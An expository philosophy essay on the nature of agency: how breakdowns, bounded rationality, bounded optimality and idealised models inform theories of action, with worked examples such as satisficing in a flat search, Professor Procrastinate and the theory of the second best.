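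The inference assumes that damage removes a part and leaves the rest working as before, an assumption neuropsychologists call subtractivity. If the rest reorganises, a patient's behaviour may reveal a new arrangement rather than the old one with a piece missing. Brains can reorganise. Blakemore and colleagues describe people who have lost an arm and feel a touch on the face as a touch on the missing arm, because the part of the cortex that used to serve the arm has changed its connections. Many amputees can also move their phantom limb at first but later lose this ability, which the researchers explain by suggesting that the brain's predictions adapt when no movement follows. If the brain adapts like this after an amputation, it may well adapt after a stroke too.

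Even without reorganisation, a lesion may not remove a single part. *The Role of White Matter Disconnection in the Symptoms* points out that the lesions behind anarchic hand syndrome usually include the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, and that different lesions produce different mixtures of symptoms. The fault may therefore lie in a connection between parts. Pacherie mentions a patient who gripped the examiner's fingers and could not let go on his own initiative, however hard he tried, but released them at once when the examiner ordered him to.

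Pacherie concluded from such details that the comparator model leaves something out. In her view, the low-level comparisons seem to work normally in both anarchic hand syndrome and utilisation behaviour, so they cannot explain why one patient disowns the action and the other does not. Another theory holds that people know what they are doing by fitting it into a story about themselves, but this does not explain the difference either. Healthy people also sometimes respond automatically to objects, especially when they have just woken up. Pacherie thinks they do not disown these actions, even those that conflict with their plans, because they are able to stop.

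She suggests that carrying out one's own intention produces a further awareness, perhaps a feeling of effort. Someone with an anarchic hand tries to control it and feels that her will is powerless. Someone with utilisation behaviour has lost the ability to form such intentions, so he cannot experience his actions as unwilled. This is partly speculation, although electrical stimulation of one area at the front of the brain can give people an urge to move without any movement. It is more certain that intending an action, performing it and sensing that one is performing it are distinct. They occur together in an agent whose capacities all work, so a philosopher who studied only such agents could easily take them for one thing.

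### Cases that changed the theories

Philosophers have used everyday failures in a similar way. In *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970), Davidson set out two principles that seem obviously true of an agent who is functioning well. The first is that if she judges one action better than another, she wants to do it more. The second is that if she wants to do one action more than another and believes she is free to do either, she will do the one she wants more if she does either intentionally. Together these principles seem to rule out weakness of will.

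Davidson's example of weakness of will is a man in bed who remembers that he has not brushed his teeth. He reflects that his teeth are strong and that getting up will spoil his night, so he decides that, all things considered, he should stay in bed. But the feeling that he ought to brush them overcomes him, and he wearily gets up. To explain such cases, Davidson distinguished a judgement about what one's reasons support from an outright judgement that an action is better. The man's reasons, taken together, support staying in bed, but his outright judgement favours getting up, and he acts on that. He is irrational because he fails to draw the conclusion that his reasons, taken together, support.

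The case casts doubt on the assumption that the result of weighing everything settles what an agent does. Davidson may not have gone far enough, since it seems possible to conclude outright that one should stay in bed and still get up. If so, at least one of his two principles is also false.

In *Desiring the Bad* (1979), Michael Stocker argued that people can value something without wanting it. Someone who is exhausted, depressed or in despair may see clearly that something would be good but feel no desire for it. He also argued that people can want something because it is bad, as when someone in a rage wants to do harm. Many philosophers had assumed that an agent wants only what seems good to her, and wants it because it seems good. Smith took account of cases like Stocker's in *The Moral Problem*. He held that someone who judges an action right will be motivated to do it unless she is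 practically irrational, and that depression and apathy can break this connection. This preserves the connection for ideal agents, but Smith must then explain why losing it is always a failure of rationality, since a tired person may seem to lack energy rather than reason.

Mark Twain's *Huckleberry Finn* contains a harder case for theories that begin with deliberation. Huck helps Jim escape from slavery, although he believes that he is stealing from Jim's owner and ought to turn him in. When he has the chance to do so, he lies to protect Jim and blames himself for being weak. On Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's reading in *Praise, Blame, and the Whole Self* (1999), Huck has come to see Jim as a fellow human being during the time he and Jim spend together, and he responds to that even though he cannot put it into an argument.

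Arpaly argues in *On Acting Rationally Against One's Best Judgment* (2000) that someone can be more rational in acting against her best judgement than in following it. She describes Emily, who believes that she should finish her doctorate in chemistry but grows restless and unhappy and leaves on impulse. Emily thinks she is being irrational, but the programme does not suit her, and her unhappiness is a response to good evidence that she has ignored in her deliberations. Her case challenges the assumption that an agent's considered judgement is the best guide to what she has reason to do. Similarly, the woman with the unfinished report broke her resolution, but if the report was pointless and the messages were urgent, the resolution may have been the mistake.

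In *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015), David Shoemaker builds a theory of responsibility by considering people to whom we have mixed reactions, including psychopaths and people with clinical depression, dementia or mild intellectual disabilities. We may despise a psychopath for his cruelty yet doubt that anger at him makes sense, since he may be unable to take other people's feelings seriously. Someone with a mild intellectual disability may care a great deal about others but find it hard to weigh up and defend her decisions. Shoemaker concludes that there are three kinds of responsibility. An action can express a person's character, reflect her judgement about reasons, or show how much regard she has for others. Each kind calls for different reactions and depends on different capacities.

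His argument casts doubt on the assumption that responsibility is a single thing that a fully working agent has and other people have to a lesser degree. Such an agent has all three kinds, so the differences between them are easy to miss. The reasoning resembles an inference from dissociations, but its evidence is our reactions to people, and we may react badly to people whose conditions we do not understand. Berdini (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism Reframed*, uses disorders of agency to argue against Korsgaard's theory. She argues that people with these disorders are genuine agents, and that Korsgaard's norms are neither necessary nor sufficient to account for what they do. For a better account of their responsibility, she draws on Hanna Pickard's work on clinical practice, which separates holding patients responsible from blaming them.

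### Discovery and explanation

One objection to starting from breakdowns is that we need some idea of the working case before we can call anything a breakdown, as Hornsby argued about people who lack self-control. We could therefore start with the working case instead.

The order in which we discover things can differ from the order in which we explain them. In 1889, Joseph von Mering and Oskar Minkowski removed a dog's pancreas and found that the dog developed diabetes, which is how physiologists learned that the pancreas helps to control blood sugar. A textbook first describes what a healthy pancreas does, then explains the disease as the loss of that function. Mering and Minkowski had to be able to tell a sick dog from a healthy one, but they did not need a theory of the pancreas. Likewise, people could distinguish mistakes from accidents long before Austin, without any account of the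 stages of action.

This is a good defence of studying breakdowns first, but it still leaves working capacities first in explanation. Austin went further about freedom. He held that we understand "freely" through its opposites, because to say someone acted freely is only to deny that she acted under duress or in some other unfree way. Even if he was right about that word, the idea is hard to extend to abilities. Being able to reach for a cup is more than not having paralysis, optic ataxia or an anarchic hand. We also need to explain why duress makes an action unfree and a head cold does not, and we would naturally do so by citing something that duress interferes with.

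Still, studying breakdowns can change our idea of a working agent. Before Davidson, a philosopher might have described a healthy agent as one who judges what is best and does it. Afterwards, the description had to include a step from weighing reasons to reaching a conclusion. Sometimes we also have to change our minds about what has broken down. Huck's lie looks like a failure of will if we take his considered judgement as the standard, but Arpaly argues that this standard is wrong. So we need only a rough idea of a working agent to recognise a breakdown, and the breakdown can correct that idea.

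A more serious limitation is that this method finds only the failures that people notice as failures. People make excuses when something has gone wrong, and neurologists see patients whose behaviour is strange or distressing. An embezzler may spend years gathering accurate information and carefully planning a theft, then carry it out without a slip. He has no mistake to excuse and no symptoms that would bring him to a neurologist, so someone who knew agency only through its breakdowns would have no reason to study him.

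## Can agency be studied without an ideal?

Philosophers who begin with breakdowns and those who begin with the ideal agent usually both assume that we understand defective agency through agency that works. For Velleman, Smith and Korsgaard, the reference case is an agent who works perfectly. Millgram rejects this approach and thinks we should describe each kind of bounded agent on its own terms.

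### Staying on a mission

The argument starts from what Millgram calls determination, an agent's tendency to carry on with what it is doing when something gets in the way. The person walking across the parking lot has it, unlike the kicked ball. The philosopher Jenann Ismael had described self-governing systems as built to carry out their plans despite physical disturbances, and Millgram adds that agents also have to withstand reasons to give up their plans. A friend of his has decided, for the sake of her sanity, to keep a day a week free for things like gardening and trail running. But an injured colleague needs her to cover a class, or her hard drive crashes, or a student needs help. Each is a good reason to give up the day, and if she gave in to all of them, she would never have one. In her case, part of being an agent is being able to protect that time.

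An agent stays on a mission, which need not be a goal. A goal can be completed, so someone walking to a shop stops when she gets there. A politician committed to serving her constituents never finishes, and as circumstances change she may have to abandon every goal she started with to stay on the same mission.

Whatever helps an agent stay on its mission has drawbacks, and it may help in one setting and hinder in another. Money gets people past obstacles, but managing a fortune can leave no time for anything else. Good health is useful to an explorer, but in a war with mass conscription the army takes the healthy, while the sick can carry on with their own plans. An official who refuses all favours will do well in a transparent institution but get nothing done where her colleagues do their jobs only in return for favours.

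Millgram thinks the same is true of an agent's whole design. A goal-driven agent acts only to satisfy its desires. His example is a social climber in pre-revolutionary France who cares only about his standing among the nobility. When the revolution abolishes the aristocracy, he has nothing left to pursue and becomes apathetic or flails.

A plan-driven agent, as the philosopher Michael Bratman describes it, sticks to a plan it has adopted unless something special makes it reconsider. Candace Vogler noticed that planning works best when other people plan too and everyone has resources to spare, so this disposition may not be enough to keep an agent on a mission. For example, a person so poor that a small unexpected bill upsets the whole month will keep having to make new plans.

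A feedback-driven agent does more of whatever is going well and less of whatever is going badly. It can find new goals when its old ones stop mattering, so it would cope with the revolution better than the social climber would. But it is vulnerable to addiction, because a drug acts directly on the feeling that things are going well, and the agent may end up caring about nothing else. Agents driven only by goals or plans can't become addicted in this way.

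These cases do not prove that every possible design has a weakness. Human beings combine several designs, since they have goals, make plans and respond to how things are going. Such a mixture probably copes with more environments, but its parts can interfere with each other. If feedback can override a plan that has stopped making sense, it can also override a sensible plan to stay off heroin.

### An agent that could change without limit

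Korsgaard compares an agent's design to a country's constitution, and countries sometimes replace their constitutions. An ideal agent might therefore be one that replaced its own design whenever its environment called for a different one. People do this to some extent. A researcher explores questions tentatively, but if she becomes a dean, she has to learn a different way of making decisions. An ideal agent would need to be able to change its design without limit, because nobody can list in advance every environment it might meet.

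Millgram compares such an agent to Zelig, the hero of a Woody Allen film, who fits in wherever he goes and seems to speak French among the French and German in Germany. Real people cannot speak languages they have not learned, but a defender of the ideal could accept that, because ideals are often out of reach. The more serious objection is that we do not understand what such an agent would be.

Suppose that Zelig moves from a society that persecutes people like him to a newly founded kibbutz. People in the first society fit in out of fear, while those on the kibbutz fit in because they believe in what they are building. To fit in properly, Zelig has to have the right motive in each place. But fear gave him his stake in fitting in, and on the kibbutz the fear is gone, so it is unclear whether he is still on the same mission. We can explain what keeps a goal-driven agent on its mission, because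 it still wants the goal. We have no such account for an agent that might replace its goals, plans and feelings with something nobody has thought of yet. Millgram therefore concludes that we do not know what determination would be in an ideal agent, and that we cannot use that agent to understand actual ones.

The inference from a changed stake to a changed mission is doubtful. A girl may practise the piano because her parents make her and continue as an adult because she loves it, but she has been learning the piano all along. Millgram allows that people sometimes manage changes like this, but he claims that we lack a general account that would cover every change.

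A defender might say that Zelig is on the same mission as long as something in him keeps steering him towards fitting in, whatever he feels about it. But if that something never changes, it is a fixed part of his design, and some environment may defeat it, as drugs defeat an agent that relies on its feelings. If it can change too, we still have to explain what keeps him on his mission. The desire to do what makes sense, which Velleman thinks no agent can lose, would not work as the fixed part. It would make Zelig want to understand himself, but he could do that perfectly well while giving up on fitting in.

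The argument therefore seriously weakens the idea of an agent who stays on its mission everywhere. It also counts against Smith's ideal agent, who would do what she has most reason to do in any situation she could face. But it does not show that every ideal must cover every situation. We can describe a planner who works perfectly in an orderly society: she thinks before she adopts a plan, keeps to it when she is tempted and reconsiders when something important changes. She would be an ideal relative to that environment, and we could use her to understand a planner in the same society who gives up at the first temptation.

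Millgram's own proposal seems to need reference cases like this. He recommends working as botanists used to, examining how one type of bounded agent after another completes its mission in the environments that suit it. A botanist usually describes a species from a healthy plant in suitable soil, but she doesn't need an ideal plant that would flourish in both deserts and swamps.

Calling an agent "bounded" does not commit anyone to such an ideal either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* distinguishes two ways to describe a young child's limits as a runner. Saying that she cannot run a mile in under four minutes only reports what she is unable to do, while saying that she is not an excellent runner measures her against a standard. The term "bounded" requires only the first kind of description.

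If an ideal is relative to an environment, someone has to choose the environment, and a theorist who chooses it after seeing how the agent behaves can excuse any failure. The addict's design, for example, works well in a world without drugs. We need some independent reason for the choice, such as where the agent lives or what someone built it to do.

### Choosing what is good enough

Millgram takes his approach from research on bounded rationality, which deals with how agents decide with limited time and mental powers. Herbert Simon, who did much to found the subject in the 1950s, argued that it is often rational to satisfice, which means setting a threshold for what is good enough and taking the first option that reaches it. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, describe, for example, someone who wants to win at least $5 and has seven gambles to choose from. She takes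 the second, which pays between $5.50 and $9.75, and does not look at the remaining five.

Satisficing can be better than looking for the best option once we count the effort of looking. Suppose a woman is searching for a flat in a large city. She would rate the flats anywhere from 0 to 100, with every rating equally likely, and we subtract 2 points for the time and trouble of each viewing. Her average results under five rules would be as follows.

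| Rule | Viewings | Rating of flat | Cost of search | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first flat | 1 | 50 | 2 | 48 |
| Take the first rated 60 or more | 2.5 | 80 | 5 | 75 |
| Take the first rated 80 or more | 5 | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| Take the first rated 90 or more | 10 | 95 | 20 | 75 |
| View 20 and take the best | 20 | 95 | 40 | 55 |

The best threshold is 80. If she has found a flat rated 80, the next one has a one-in-five chance of being better, and if it is better it will be by 10 points on average. Another viewing would therefore gain her 2 points on average, which equals the 2 points she loses by making it. If she lost 8 points per viewing, the same reasoning would give a threshold of 60.

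Satisficing is a heuristic, a quick rule that gives good enough answers most of the time. On what Millgram calls the old-school view of bounded rationality, a heuristic is a quicker substitute for a method we know to be correct. The correct method, maximising expected utility, would take too long. The woman in the example fits this view well, because she has a rating for every flat and knows how the ratings are spread.

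More recent work drops the assumption that there is always a correct method. Suppose the woman has just arrived in the city. She doesn't know what the flats are like or how much longer a commute she would accept for a view of the river, so she has no ratings to apply a threshold to. She can still decide to take the first flat that is dry, quiet and within half an hour of her office. Millgram thinks real decisions are often like this. Hardly anyone has preferences consistent enough to give them a utility function, and if the list of options is endless, there may be no best one.

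He seems right that a heuristic can be reasonable without approximating anything. But we still need a way to tell good heuristics from bad ones. Taking the first flat with a blue door would be a worse rule than hers, because she might well end up somewhere damp and noisy. We could show this by comparing how many people who use each rule want to move out within a year. This is a modest standard that doesn't require knowing what the perfect choice would have been.

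### The best program for a given machine

Other researchers keep an ideal and build the agent's limits into it. In 1995 the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, argued that artificial intelligence had relied for too long on an ideal that no machine could meet. A perfectly rational agent follows the rule

*f*ₒₚₜ = the *f* that maximises *V*(*f*, *E*)

where *f* assigns an action to every series of perceptions the agent might have, *E* is the set of environments it might be in, and *V* is the expected utility of following *f* there. The formula leaves out the time it takes to work out what to do. A chess program that calculated every possible continuation would choose the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, and it would still be calculating after it had lost on time.

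One response is to tell the agent to weigh the cost of thinking against the benefit each time it makes a decision, as I. J. Good proposed in 1971. But working out how much thought a decision deserves also takes thought, and it can be harder than the decision itself. Russell and Subramanian get round this by asking what a designer should do. A designer chooses a program, and the program then produces all the thinking and acting. The best program is

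*l*ₒₚₜ = the *l* in *L*(*M*) that maximises *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*)

where *M* is the machine, *L*(*M*) is the set of programs it can run, and *V* is now the expected utility of running program *l* on that machine in those environments. An agent with such a program is bounded-optimal. Since the formula considers only programs that the machine can run, the standard is always one that some program meets.

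Their simplest example has three procedures for choosing an action. One takes 2 seconds and earns an average reward of 0.2, another takes 5 seconds and earns 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and earns 0.7. If the machine has 4 seconds, the best program is the 2-second procedure. With 6 seconds, it is the 5-second procedure, and with 8, the 7-second one.

Now suppose the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next ten seconds, and the machine then acts on the best recommendation it has. The 7-second procedure will finish before the deadline only three times in ten, so running it alone is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the machine runs the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one, it will have only the weaker recommendation half the time and the stronger one three times in ten. This is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no other sequence does better.

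So no procedure is best everywhere, as Millgram would expect, but there is a best program for each machine and set of environments. This gives a precise meaning to an ideal that is relative to an environment. It also avoids his complaint that hardly anyone has a utility function, because the utility function belongs to the designer and the program need not contain it. Russell and Subramanian apply their theory to a mail-sorting machine, which needs no goals of its own. It reads the address on each letter and has to send the letter to the right bin before the next one arrives. The people who run it want accurate sorting, few rejected letters and no jams.

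Zelig would also be less puzzling if someone had designed him to fit in, because we could then say what his mission was however much he changed. Russell and Subramanian expect that some learning agents will have to rewrite themselves as they become obsolete. We could still use the designer's utility function to judge whether such an agent was doing well, but the rewritten agent might no longer pursue what the designer wanted.

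An agent can also gain some independence from its environment by using a faster machine. Russell and Subramanian describe a program that is not given its deadline in advance, so it runs a series of procedures suited to longer and longer deadlines. On a machine four times as fast, it sorted more letters, and sorted them more accurately, than programs tailored to particular rates of arrival. But the environments differed only in how much time they allowed. They did not differ in which actions were better than others, which is what the revolution changed for the social climber.

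Das thinks bounded optimality is the right goal for designing agents but points out two difficulties. The designer has to decide which problems the agent is likely to face, and even then usually can't find a program that is provably the best. Staff at a sorting office can count the letters that come in, but it is much less clear what range of lives to consider when working out the best way for a person to make decisions.

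### Heuristics in human minds

Lieder and Griffiths apply bounded optimality to people in what they call resource-rational analysis. For a single decision, the best heuristic is

*h*ₒₚₜ = the *h* in *H* that maximises (expected utility of the result − expected cost of using *h*)

where *H* is the set of heuristics that a person's brain can carry out, and the cost is the time and mental effort that she could have spent on something else. The threshold of 80 for the flats is the answer to a problem of this form. People do not normally solve such problems in their heads. Lieder and Griffiths propose that evolution, childhood development and learning have already done most of the work, and that we should expect heuristics to suit what people and their ancestors have experienced, not the world exactly as it is.

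The formula gives researchers a standard to compare people with. In one kind of experiment, people judge whether more dots are moving left or right. They earn points for correct answers, so they do best by being accurate but also quick enough to fit in many judgements. Lieder and Griffiths report that people in these experiments gather more information before answering than the best balance of speed and accuracy requires, although psychologists have often concluded that people think too little before they decide. Researchers had to work out the best balance to find this. However, this ideal is only the best way to do one task, and it doesn't show what an ideal agent would be like in general.

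The method risks explaining too much. When people do not behave as the model predicts, researchers are supposed to revise their assumptions about the task or about people's mental limits and try again. If they could posit a hidden limit for every lapse, they could show that every lapse was the best use of limited resources, just as a theorist who draws enough distinctions can make anyone's preferences consistent. Lieder and Griffiths therefore ask researchers to base the limits on evidence, and they accept that people may still fall well short of the model at the end of an analysis. They also present resource rationality as a method for building models of the mind, not as a new standard for judging people.

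### Deliberating under scarcity

The philosopher Jennifer Morton does want to judge people, but by standards that depend on their circumstances. She proposed an ecological theory of good deliberation in 2011 and applied it in 2017 to people short of money. Sampson (2022) sets out and rejects her view in *Do the Standards of Rationality Depend on Resource Context?* Her main example is Herb, who borrows money at exorbitant interest month after month. He would prefer to be out of debt, and he knows he could get out by claiming a tax credit, giving up lattes and avoiding parking tickets.

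Most theories of rationality imply that Herb is irrational, because he knowingly frustrates his own aims. Morton disagrees. She holds that people should deliberate in ways that reliably achieve their ends in their usual circumstances, given their mental capacities. Herb does this with his habit of thinking about the short term, which usually works best for someone with so little money, even though it frustrates his aims on this occasion.

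Morton relies on experiments about how scarcity affects thinking. Researchers tested 464 sugarcane farmers in India before the harvest, when they were poor, and again after it, when they had money. Before the harvest, the farmers solved fewer puzzles and were slower and less accurate on a test of mental control. In another experiment, volunteers fired blueberries at targets in a computer game. Players with few shots used them more efficiently, starting with the first shot. But they also borrowed more shots from later rounds, often in ways that made them less likely to win.

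This is good evidence that scarcity changes how people think and that the change can bring gains as well as losses, but weaker evidence that the change is good for them on balance. The farmers' results fit the simpler idea that worrying about money leaves less attention for other things, and the borrowing in the game did harm. Everyday cases support Morton's view better. A tenant who will lose her home unless she finds the rent by Friday is probably right to focus on the rent and think about her pension later.

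Sampson thinks that scarcity often makes people irrational, and that we can say so without blaming them. In other cases, he suggests, scarcity changes what they want. A player who sees that she has too few shots to win may sensibly decide to do her best in the current round. That is a fair point about the game, but it does not fit Herb, who still prefers to be out of debt. Sampson adds that if someone habitually acts against a goal, her preferences have plausibly changed. The experiment on phone use counts against this, because many people in it accepted limits on a habit, which suggests that they still wanted to break it.

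Much depends on how easily people can switch to thinking about the long term when it matters. Morton thinks it is very hard, because we deliberate in ways that we rarely notice and do not revise from one purchase to the next. Sampson replies that poor people switch all the time, since most of them do not shoplift or sell drugs even though it might benefit them in the short term. But this is weaker evidence than he supposes, because someone who never considers shoplifting has not switched to long-term thinking to reject it.

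The best program for a machine will sometimes produce a bad action, because checking for every exception would take too long. In the same way, Herb's habit of thinking could be the best one available to him even though buying the latte is a mistake. Sampson holds that people should use whatever norms best achieve their ends given their mental capacities, so he does not expect Herb to reason like someone with unlimited time. But if Herb could spot the important exceptions with little effort, a better habit would be available to him, and Morton's defence of Herb's current habit would fail.

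Morton (2024), in *Trapped in the Present*, goes further and defines poverty partly as being in a context that systematically undermines a reasonable agent's ability to act for her future. This suggests changing Herb's circumstances before trying to change Herb, for example by paying him the tax credit without making him apply. Sampson could support the same policy as a way of allowing for irrational behaviour. Morton and Sampson would disagree about someone who had no better habit available to him, since Morton would say that his reasoning was in order. But if Herb became comfortably off and still never thought beyond the end of the week, Morton too would have to call his way of thinking defective.

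## When does an idealised model give the wrong answer?

A debt adviser who treated Herb as an ideal agent might tell him to take out one large loan at a low rate and use it to pay off his expensive small ones. This would save him a lot of money if he then stopped borrowing. But if he carried on, he would soon have the large loan and a new set of small ones. The advice would be bad even if the adviser's sums were correct, because it wrongly assumes that Herb will stop borrowing.

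Many false assumptions barely affect a model's answer. Physicists ignore air resistance when they first work out how a pendulum swings, and they get nearly the right answer. So we need a way to tell when an idealisation matters.

### Leaving something out and getting it wrong

In 1987 the philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguished abstraction, which leaves a feature out of a description without denying that it is there, from idealisation, which asserts something false. A bus timetable that doesn't mention the colour of the buses is abstract, while one that assumes the roads are always clear is idealised. O'Neill thought that most critics who accused moral theories of being too abstract were really objecting to idealisation. All reasoning leaves things out, and an argument that doesn't depend on how much self-control people have applies to everyone, but one that depends on perfect self-control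 may apply to nobody.

It is easy to idealise by accident. Herb's adviser gives advice that works only if Herb has self-control, so he has assumed that Herb has it. He may never mention self-control, and so believe that he has left it out rather than assumed it.

Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) defines idealisation as the intentional introduction of distortion into scientific theories, and distinguishes three reasons for doing it. A Galilean idealisation makes a problem easier to solve and can be removed later. Physicists who ignore air resistance, for instance, can later add a term for drag. A minimalist idealisation keeps only the factors that make a difference to what one wants to explain. An economist who wants to know why people drove less after petrol prices rose may treat every driver as a careful calculator, on the grounds that drivers' moods and mistakes would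 not change the overall pattern. Modellers may also use several models with different false assumptions because no single model does everything they need. A town planner might use one in which drivers always take the fastest route and another in which they always take their usual one.

In *Idealization*, Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014) argue that each of these types has its own justification. In *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization*, Walmsley argues that the classification misdescribes ensemble modelling, an important way scientists use many models together. But the classification still suggests what to ask someone who assumes a perfectly rational agent. If the assumption is a first step, we can ask what the next step is. If it is a claim that people's lapses make no difference, we can ask for evidence.

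### Professor Procrastinate

The best-known case in which an agent's lapses do make a difference is about a professor who procrastinates. Holly Smith published the first version in 1978, and Jackson and Pargetter's *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986) used the case to defend a theory of what people ought to do.

An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book, and he is the best person for the job. Suppose the outcome is worth 10 if he accepts and writes the review. If he declines, the editor will find a less suitable reviewer, which is worth 5. If he accepts and never writes it, nobody will review the book, which is worth 0. He could write the review if he accepted, but he would keep putting it off.

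An ideal agent would write the review, so he should accept. Now suppose instead that the professor writes it with probability *p*. Accepting is then worth

*p* × 10 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = 10*p*

which is more than 5 only if *p* is above 0.5.

| Chance that he writes | Value of accepting | Value of declining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 5 | Accept, by 5 |
| 80% | 8 | 5 | Accept, by 3 |
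| 50% | 5 | 5 | No difference |
| 30% | 3 | 5 | Decline, by 2 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | Decline, by 5 |

If the professor has an 80% chance of writing a review, an editor who assumes he always writes them is mistaken but will still make the right choice. If the chance is 30%, the same assumption leads to the wrong choice. An editor who assumed that he never finished anything could also choose wrongly, and would lose 3 by turning him away when the chance was really 80%.

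How reliable the professor needs to be depends on the stakes. In Smith's version, a graduate student needs comments on a paper before a job talk, and will get no job offer if the professor agrees to read it and doesn't. If we value that outcome at −90 instead of 0, accepting is worth 10*p* − 90(1 − *p*), and he should accept only if *p* is above 0.95. So an idealisation that was harmless for the book review could be harmful here, even though the professor is just as reliable.

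A model that assumes an ideal agent can also make useful options look worthless. Suppose the professor could ask a colleague to nag him, which would raise his chance of writing the book review from 30% to 80% but annoy him enough to subtract 1 from the value of accepting. Accepting would then be worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, which is better than declining. For an ideal agent, nagging would only reduce the value of accepting from 10 to 9. Similarly, someone who assumed people had perfect self-control would see no point in the limits that participants in the phone experiment set for themselves.

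### What he ought to do

Jackson and Pargetter are actualists. They think whether the professor ought to accept depends on what would actually happen if he did, so he ought to decline. Possibilists think he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), the two sides can agree about what he is able to do. They disagree about whether a failure he could avoid should count when he decides what to do now.

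Possibilists argue that people should not escape a duty just because they are disposed to neglect it. In an extreme case, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could kill nobody, but a simple version of actualism implies that he ought to kill the one person today. Actualists reply that acting on a possibilist duty can have terrible results, as it would for the graduate student. They add that a friend who knew the professor well would advise him to decline.

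Possibilists can agree that the advice should be given and still deny that it is true. Fred Feldman imagines a child who always does the opposite of what people tell him. If hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we should not tell him to turn right, although that is what he ought to do.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "ought". Chung (2019), in *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate*, presents the case as one where there is something to be said for both "he ought to accept and write" and "he ought not to accept". Possibilists can say that he ought unconditionally to accept and write, and that he ought to decline given that he won't write. Jackson and Pargetter think that both statements are true without any condition, because the statements are about different sets of options. Accepting and writing is the best thing he could do over the coming weeks, while declining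 is the better of the two replies he could give today.

Jackson and Pargetter argue that he could still do everything he ought, even though he cannot both accept and decline. If he accepted and wrote the review, it would not be true that he would fail to write it, so he would never have had a duty to decline. Their view requires them to reject the principle that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them.

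Travis Timmerman describes a "practical ought" that takes a person's shortcomings into account. It may require her to do something wrong now to stop herself from doing something worse later. It seems sensible to consider these shortcomings when she is deciding what to do, but not when others are deciding whether to blame her. A colleague deciding whether to blame the professor can point out that he could have accepted the invitation and written the review. When the professor is deciding whether to accept, he needs to know how likely he is to write it.

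But he should not treat every prediction about himself as a fixed fact. Suppose he would fail to write the review only because he would accept with the intention of breaking his promise. Then he can decide to keep it, and his bad intention doesn't excuse him for declining. If nothing he could decide today would get the review written, he should treat his failure as fixed and plan for it. For philosophers called securitists, the crucial question is whether a person can secure the later action by what she intends now.

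### The second best

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that when people cannot reach an ideal, getting as close to it as they can may be a mistake. An economy reaches an optimum only if it meets several conditions. If it cannot meet one of them, meeting the others may make things worse. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* explains that when an economy violates two or more conditions, removing one violation may not help, and adding another could improve things.

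Suppose a factory pollutes a river and has no competitors, so it charges high prices and sells little. The lack of competition and the pollution are both departures from the optimum. If the government brings in competitors but cannot stop the pollution, prices will fall and production will rise. The river will then get dirtier, and people may end up worse off.

Correcting one of a person's defects can leave her worse off if another remains. Suppose a woman has to be at the station by 9:00. The journey takes 30 minutes, but she thinks it takes 20. Her watch is 10 minutes fast, though she doesn't know it. She leaves when the watch shows 8:40, which is really 8:30, and arrives on time. If a friend corrects the watch, she leaves at 8:40 and arrives ten minutes late. An ideal agent would have an accurate watch and know how long the journey takes, but this woman is better off with a fast watch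 as long as she underestimates the journey.

Enoch's *Against Utopianism* (2018) gives a simpler example. Perhaps the best thing you could do is cross the street. If you can't get all the way across, it does not follow that you should get as close to the other side as possible.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests that the best option we can achieve may still be the closest to the ideal, if we measure closeness by things that are valuable in themselves and more of each is always better. Being on time may be valuable in itself, unlike having an accurate watch, and by that measure the fast watch brings the woman closer to the ideal. This is a reasonable way to defend the idea of approximation, but it makes the idea less useful as a guide, because we have to know how the fast watch affects her arrival time before we can tell that it brings her closer.

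### Ideal standards for limited thinkers

*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* argues that the theory of the second best, which people usually apply to policies, also matters for the abstract principles behind them. The theory raises a problem for standards of rationality that nobody can fully meet. For example, an ideally rational thinker's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, so her confidence that it will rain and her confidence that it won't add up to 100%. No human manages this across all their beliefs. If getting closer to the ideal could make a person worse off, it is unclear why they should care about it.

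Julia Staffel argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) that the ideal still matters because thinkers can benefit from approximating it in the right way. Suppose a man is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60% confident that it won't. A common way to score inaccuracy is to count a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, square the difference between his confidence in each claim and its value, and add the results. A lower score means he is more accurate.

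| Confidence in rain | Confidence in no rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 55% | 55% | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If he lowers both figures to 55%, he becomes more accurate whether or not it rains. If he lowers only his confidence that it will stay dry, to 50%, his beliefs also add up to 110%, but he becomes less accurate than he was at first if it stays dry. So moving straight towards the nearest beliefs that obey the laws of probability guarantees an improvement, but reducing the excess in other ways may not.

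This answers the problem of the second best well where it applies. Every step the man takes towards the ideal is an improvement, even if he never reaches it. However, the calculation leaves out the time and effort of the correction, and it measures how accurate his beliefs are, not how well his life goes. When the friend corrects the woman's fast watch, her beliefs about the time become more accurate, but she arrives late.

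Jennifer Carr defends ideal standards differently in *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (2022). Ideal theories of rational belief set human limits aside, while non-ideal theories look for norms that most people can meet most of the time. Carr considers what each kind of evaluation means and what it is for, so that we can value one without giving up the other. For example, a student might check a long proof carefully and still miss a subtle mistake. Her reasoning was flawed by an ideal standard, but she did as well as anyone could expect by a standard suited to people. Both judgements seem true, and a teacher might need the first to correct the proof and the second to decide how to treat the student.

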